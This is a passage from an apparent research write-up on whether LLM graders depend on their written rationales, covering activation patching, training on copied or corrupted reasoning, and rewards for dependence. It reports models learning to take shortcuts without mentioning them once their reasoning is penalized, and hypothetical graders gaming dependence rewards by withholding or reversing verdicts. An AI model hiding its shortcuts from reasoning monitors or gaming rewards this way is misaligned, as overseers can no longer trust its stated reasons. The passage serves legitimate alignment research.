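The table gives invented results for two graders that both initially assign A a 95% probability. One relies mainly on its rationale and the other mainly bypasses it.

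| Activations copied into the first run | Source run | Relying grader: chance of A | Bypassing grader: chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Same answers, reversed rationale | 15% | 90% |
| Input | Same answers, reversed rationale | 95% | 95% |
| Input, with rationale held fixed | Exchanged answers, sound rationale | 85% | 20% |
| Rationale | Exchanged answers, sound rationale | 90% | 80% |

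If the last row showed a large drop instead, the grader would be using the rationale's positions to work out a judgment that the rationale's words don't convey. Measuring only the total effect of those positions could make such a grader seem to rely on its reasons.

Some of the movement could come from disturbing the grader, so the test needs controls. One control copies the same number of randomly chosen input positions from the third run, with the rationale held fixed. Another replaces the rationale with unrelated text of the same length, such as train timetables. Replacing the reasons may make a grader that relies on them less confident in A, but reversing them should move it much further towards B.

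Copying one token at a time gives noisy results (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, 2026), so it is better to start with the whole rationale and then narrow the patch to particular sentences or layers. When the grader's probability is close to 0 or 1, changes in log-odds are more informative than changes in probability. For example, a fall from 99.9% to 99% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it cuts the odds by a factor of about ten.

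Backup pathways are a harder problem. Feldhus and colleagues found that larger models can send a judgment through several equivalent routes, so blocking one may not change the verdict even if the grader normally uses it. In Sun, Yeo and colleagues' experiment, patching one layer flipped 14–47% of verdicts, while patching all layers flipped 52–86%.

Patching several places together can recover more of an effect than patching one, but it may still leave much of the effect unexplained. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes patches meant to recover the effect of a suggestion in the prompt. Patching filler words in the response recovered 11.4% of the effect in one model, and patching the question recovered 11.3% in another. Patching both places recovered 16.2% in the first model and 19.3% in the second. A small effect from one narrow patch is therefore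 weak evidence that a grader ignores its rationale.

Patching can also create combinations that never occur normally, such as input activations that represent B as the kind answer alongside rationale activations that represent A as the kind answer. A grader's response to this conflict might reveal little about its usual behaviour. Repeating the test with answers that differ only slightly would reduce the conflict, but would also make the effects smaller and require more pairs.

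## What training on written reasoning does to its use

Swapping, truncating and patching can show whether a trained grader relies on its reasons. To find out whether training creates or weakens that reliance, researchers have to train similar models in different ways and compare them. Most of these experiments use puzzles, mathematics or code instead of grading. Some measure reliance, some measure honesty about shortcuts, and some measure only accuracy.

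### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

The most encouraging result for copying comes from Yu and colleagues. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for correct answers, its reasoning came to have almost no causal importance on many tasks, meaning that cutting it short barely changed the answer. They chose eight of these tasks, including matrix rotation, bit counting, small sudokus and tsumego (Go problems). OpenAI's o3-mini solved examples step by step, as if teaching a student, and the researchers trained the small model to copy o3-mini's reasoning. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn how to approach the tasks rather than learn the tasks directly. Then they again rewarded it only for correct answers.

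The table gives approximate scores at the end of training. Sufficiency is how often a second model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it sees both the reasoning and the question.

| Copied examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without copying and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. The reasoning also became more concrete. On a matrix task where the model had previously written only a general plan, it now wrote out the matrix after each operation.

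This is the strongest evidence against the view that imitation teaches only the form of reasoning. If the model had only learned to sound like o3-mini, truncation should have mattered as little as before, and accuracy should have stayed near 30%. Yu and colleagues picked tasks with very low scores, which might have risen anyway, but scores stayed low for the model trained on the same tasks without imitation.

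Copying may not explain all of the improvement, though, because both measures kept improving during the reinforcement learning that followed. Before copying, the model's reasoning was probably too vague to help, so the outcome reward had no useful reasoning to reinforce. Once the model could write out intermediate steps, attempts that used them would have succeeded more often, and the outcome reward would have trained the model to rely on them. If so, a grader trained only to copy reference rationales might never learn to rely on the reasoning it writes.

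How much written reasoning helps also depends on the task. A 3-billion-parameter model can't easily apply several operations to a matrix in a single step, so writing them out can help it a lot. Written reasoning can help a grader much less when it only has to choose between a kind answer and a cold one.

High causal importance doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses what its reasoning says. Truncation also removes tokens, and each token gives the model another forward pass in which to compute. A model could need that extra computation but make no use of the words, and its answer would still change when the reasoning was cut short. In a smaller model from the same family, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between causal importance and the length of the reasoning. The rise in sufficiency makes extra computation a less likely explanation, because it shows that the reasoning contained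 enough information for another reader to reach an answer. However, the model itself may not have used that information. A better test would be to change one of the intermediate matrices and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Copying wrong or irrelevant reasoning

Experiments with mazes show that this worry is realistic. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned only from the solutions. Others also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled these search records between mazes, so each model learned to write a well-formed search of a different maze and then the correct path through the one it was given.

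On one type of maze, the models trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of problems, those trained on the correct records 79.9%, and those trained on the shuffled records 83.3%. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second type of maze and tested all the models on five types. The models trained on shuffled records outscored those trained on correct ones in nine of ten comparisons, including by 89.1% to 56.2% on the second type of maze.

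The shuffled records had no connection to the maze the model had to solve, and the trained models never wrote a valid search of that maze. The correct path therefore can't have come from the meaning of the written steps. Yet writing them, or learning to write them, made the model about eight times as successful as one trained on solutions alone. The extra computation may explain this, but the experiment doesn't test that.

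Rewarding correct paths didn't make the reasoning more reliable either. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that two of the grading teams used. On the second type of maze, the accuracy of a model trained on correct records rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Similarly, graders trained only on verdicts gave fewer of the reasons that people gave, while their accuracy held steady or rose.

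Shuffling a small share of the training records lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or passed its starting level. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. Another possibility is that a model trained mostly on correct records learns to rely on them, so a few false ones lower its accuracy, while a model trained only on false records learns to ignore them. If so, the models trained on correct records may have been using what they wrote.

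Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged the reasoning in training data in a more realistic setting. They took 4,618 mathematics solutions from a stronger reasoning model, altered them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable general model, on them. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reasoning used for training | Average accuracy |
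|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| From attempts with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers kept about two-thirds of the gain. This may understate how well they worked, because most of the remaining difference comes from three questions on the 30-question AIME 2024 exam. But a long solution that ends in a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning, so this doesn't test the effect of worthless reasoning. Performance collapsed when every digit was random, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect.

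After training on shuffled solutions, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. It had learned to mimic the wording of careful reasoning but was no more accurate than before training.

Reasoning taken from other problems helped in the mazes but did harm in mathematics, and two differences between the studies may explain why. The maze models copied a whole search from one other maze, which was at least coherent, while Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems, so a step about geometry could follow one about counting. Their model could also already reason before this training, so the training could damage that ability.

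Neither study changes a trained model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes, so neither can directly measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning. A model trained on flawed reasoning might still rely on its own. For example, it might learn from a solution full of wrong digits to check each step, then write correct steps and rely on every one. The model trained on random digits may even have relied heavily on its reasoning, if it wrote nonsense and then based its answer on it. But if the random digits also replaced the final answers in the training texts, it may instead have learned to answer at random.

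The same kind of control would be easy to run on graders. One grader would be trained to copy the reference rationale for each pair. A second would copy a rationale from another pair in which the same letter won, so the text would still favour the right letter but give reasons about different answers. A third would copy rationales shuffled without regard to the winner, which would be useless for predicting the label. If the first two gave equally accurate verdicts, the specific reasons would have added nothing to accuracy. If the third were just as accurate, the training would have improved its verdicts without teaching it to base them on the rationale.

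### Rewarding how the reasoning reads

Training a model to copy written reasoning at least gives it examples of reasoning that leads to an answer. Rewarding it for how its written reasoning reads can teach it which parts of its reasoning to leave out.

Ferreira and colleagues studied this with Llama-3.1-8B and the two tasks described earlier. In the first, the model must solve a problem without using the solution in its prompt. In the second, it must choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a profession. The model was already breaking the first rule before any training with a reward. It answered correctly 18.1 percentage points more often with the solution in its prompt than with a solution to an unrelated problem, but its output mentioned using the provided solution only 1.6 points more often.

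When the researchers picked the response that a reward model liked best out of 16, accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 74.7% to 93.3% and admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. This isn't good evidence that hidden cheating increased, because accuracy rose slightly more when the solution wasn't there, narrowing the gap between the two conditions from 17.0 to 15.1 points. The pronoun task is better evidence, because the gap in stereotyped choices widened from 7.9 to 23.1 points.

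Ferreira and colleagues also used the reward models for training. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. They then counted the cases in which the model gave the answer suggested by the forbidden cue, didn't admit using the cue, and gave a different answer without it. The table shows these cases as a share of all prompts, based on the majority of 16 responses.

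| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller reward model, told about the cue | 29.9% | 4.4% |
| Larger reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Larger reward model, told about the cue | 34.3% | 15.2% |

The rows marked "told about the cue" show results with the remedy described earlier, which adds an admission to a response when removing the cue changes the answer. Here, the researchers added the admission only if the original answer was also the one the cue suggested. This lowered the share of misleading explanations in all four comparisons. A second version, which added the admission whenever removing the cue changed the answer, also helped in most cases.

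The remedy didn't always work. When each model gave only its most likely response, training with the larger reward model produced misleading explanations on 24.8% of the mathematics problems, and the two versions of the remedy raised this to 25.6% and 29.1%. In all but one of the cases where the remedy helped on mathematics, the model still gave more misleading explanations than it had before training. The remedy also covers only the cues that researchers think to remove, so a grader trained this way to stop hiding its preference for long answers could still hide a preference for confident ones.

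Google ran into a related problem by accident. In a training run that Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

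If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent and 89 open), there were 126 at the end (about 46 silent and 80 open). The penalty would have removed only about a tenth of the open shortcuts while quadrupling the silent ones. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a great improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Penalizing the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the same accident might have had a smaller effect on another company's model.

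A matching reward gives a grader no credit for admitting a bias, whereas Google's penalty punished the admission. How much the admission reduces the reward depends on the scoring. Under Zongqi Wang and colleagues' method, a grader that names the one fatal error can add that it also preferred the longer answer and still pass, with no loss of reward. A strict meta-judge could reject the same rationale.

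### Rewarding dependence itself

Locking a grader's notes before it scores is an attempt to enforce dependence when the grader runs. Training could instead reward a grader for depending on what it writes. Yu and colleagues tried this by adding one of their two measures to the outcome reward:

R = outcome reward + β × causal importance

or

R = outcome reward + α × sufficiency.

Computing causal importance after every token would be too slow, so in training the researchers cut the reasoning at ten evenly spaced points. A reward weight of 1 worked best for both measures. Each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three further runs with the causal importance reward also ended at about the same accuracy, although the model trained only on outcomes learned faster at first. The added rewards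 didn't reliably help on tasks where the model could initially solve almost nothing, since they give no information about how to solve the task.

These results suggest that a model can depend on its written reasoning without losing accuracy. But when a measure is used as a reward, a model can learn to raise it in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, three hypothetical graders each write ten sentences of equal length and end up giving answer A a 95% probability. The scores use the full measure, with a cut after every token.

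| How the grader writes | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| Undecided until it finishes its first reason, then sure of A | 0.014 |
| Undecided until it states its verdict at the very end | 0.142 |
| Argues for B, then switches to A at the very end | 0.495 |

The first grader relies on a good reason but gets almost no bonus. The second gets ten times as much by withholding its verdict until the last sentence, even if its first nine sentences are empty remarks. The third gets the largest bonus by arguing for an answer it then rejects. With a weight of 1, the third grader's bonus is about half the reward for a correct verdict, which is a large incentive to argue this way.

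A grader that already favours A after reading the answers couldn't get this bonus just by writing neutrally, because it would still vote for A wherever its reasoning was cut off. But training could teach it to give an uncommitted verdict whenever its reasoning looks unfinished, and to commit only after a sentence like "So A is better." Its real choice could still come from the answers. Removing stated verdicts before the cuts and giving no extra credit for reversals would make this harder.

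The sufficiency reward has a different weakness. It depends on whether someone reading the model's reasoning reaches the same answer with and without the question, so a model could earn it by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested models trained on this reward with a stricter version that first removes any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained, so the models hadn't simply learned to repeat the question.

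For a grader, that check would also have to remove restatements of the two answers, because a reader given both could judge them without relying on the grader's reasons. The formula also compares the reader's two verdicts only with each other. A grader could therefore write reasons for B, vote for A and still score full marks if the reader chose B both times. To prevent this, the reward would have to require that the reader's verdicts match the grader's. Even then, it would reward reasons that logically support the grader's verdict, whether or not the verdict depended on them.

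In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewarded an actual grader for something close to dependence on its written reasons. The grader reads a user's message and a list of policies, such as a company's rules for its chatbot, and decides whether the message violates each one. In one mode, it chooses for each policy whether to write out reasons first. Whenever it does so in training, the researchers also have it judge that policy without reasons, and the reward depends on both verdicts.

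| Verdict with reasons | Verdict without reasons | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0, or 0.8 if the policy is easy to judge |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

The grader's reward is therefore highest when writing reasons corrects a mistake, and lowest when it introduces one. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rates the quality of the reasons, and a good rating can raise the reward for a correct verdict by up to half. Kazemi Rad and colleagues limit this bonus so that it can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or give unnecessary reasons a higher reward than skipping them.

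The paper describes the quality rating as a way to reward verdicts that are "correct because the reasoning was sound". But GPT-OSS-120B only reads the reasons, so its rating can't show whether the verdict is correct because of them. This method differs from a matching reward because it compares the verdict with one given without reasons.

At the end of training, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma grader corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where it wrote reasons and changed a right verdict to a wrong one in about 17%. For a Nemotron grader of the same size, the figures were 20% and 18%. The two verdicts compared in each case are separate samples, so they can differ by chance. If reasons had no effect and a grader was right 75% of the time on each attempt, about 19% of its verdicts (0.25 × 0.75) would still change from wrong to right, and as many from right to wrong. The combined total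 of about 40% is therefore not the share of cases in which reasons decided the verdict. Only the difference between the two figures, 6 points for Gemma and 2 for Nemotron, shows a benefit from reasons.

The results on hard policies are more convincing. The trained Nemotron grader's F1 on these policies was 44.9 when it had to write reasons every time and 21.8 when it wrote none. On easy policies, reasons made little difference. This agrees with the truncation results, in which models needed their reasoning mainly for hard questions.

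The special reward mostly taught the grader when to write reasons. The Gemma grader soon wrote them for nearly every policy without the reward, but for only 25% with it, or 37% when the researchers also used the quality rating. All the versions had F1 scores within two points of one another. An earlier stage, in which the grader copied reference texts, had cut the share of policies with reasons in this mode from 21.9% to 0.4%. Those texts included reasons only for the small minority of policies that were hard, so the grader may have learned to usually leave them out.

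A grader could exploit this reward by getting worse at judging without reasons. Before the quality adjustment, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1.5 if the grader's verdict without reasons is wrong and at most 1.0 if it is right. With only two possible verdicts, the grader would only have to reverse its verdict when judging without reasons. The method also scores the verdicts the grader gives without reasons, which should discourage this. Using an earlier, frozen copy of the grader for the comparison would remove the incentive.

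The experience with mazes suggests a more basic problem with comparing reasons to no reasons. This comparison measures the benefit of writing something, which might come from the extra computation. Rewarding dependence on the reasons themselves would require a comparison with a rationale of the same length that gives different reasons. But a grader rewarded for changing its vote every time its reasons changed would learn to follow false reasons as readily as true ones, and would stop checking them against the answers.

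### Which results should apply to graders

AdaGuard's results apply directly to this question because AdaGuard is a grader with two possible verdicts. They are good evidence that writing reasons can matter on hard cases, even when a grader could guess the verdict, but they don't show which reasons mattered.

Of the other results, those on rewarding how text reads seem the most likely to carry over to graders. Ferreira and colleagues' pronoun task already has only two possible answers, and it showed the clearest increase in hidden reliance on a cue. Its reward model was also much like a meta-judge, which receives a rationale but no information about what produced the verdict. We should therefore expect matching rewards to make graders less likely to disclose the shortcuts they use, at least where the references never mention them.

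Ferreira and colleagues' remedy would need some care with graders, because a verdict between two answers can easily change by chance. If an undecided grader effectively flips a coin, judging a pair once with a suspicious cue and once without will produce different verdicts half the time. In a quarter of cases, the grader will seem to have followed the cue even if the cue had no effect, and training would then penalise it at random. Judging each pair several times in both conditions would reduce this noise but multiply the computation required.

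The copying results are harder to transfer to graders, because a grader can often pick the better response by guessing and so gains less by relying on its reasoning. Suppose a model solves 5% of some puzzles without written steps and 50% with them. Under an outcome reward, using the steps increases its average reward tenfold. If a grader is right on 70% of pairs without reasons and 80% with them, using its reasons increases its average reward by only a seventh. After copying reference rationales, such a grader would have a much weaker incentive to start relying on them than Yu and colleagues' model had. We expect this incentive to be strongest on pairs that require a calculation or a check of code, and weak on ordinary chat.

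The puzzle model's scores don't carry over to graders either, because the maximum score is low when there are only two verdicts. A grader that started undecided between them and then relied completely on its copied rationales would still score well below the puzzle model's 0.4.

The maze results are less directly relevant to graders because graders are pretrained. The maze models started from random weights, whereas a grader has already been trained on millions of texts in which a conclusion follows from what comes before. That would probably make it harder for a grader to learn to write irrelevant reasons and ignore them. Pretraining doesn't rule this out, since Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on the mazes. But a search record full of coordinates is not much like ordinary prose, and a rationale that calls one answer kind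 and the other cold may be harder to ignore.

The order of training may matter more than the choice between copying and rewards. Yu and colleagues had their model copy reasoning without the final answers, then rewarded it only for correct answers. The grading teams that use matching rewards score the reasons and the verdict together throughout. Binghai Wang and colleagues found that graders contradict themselves more often when only their reasons earn a reward, which suggests that the verdict has to count toward the reward at some point. That finding doesn't settle whether a grader would rely more on its reasons if it first learned to write them and then had to use them to reach the right verdict.
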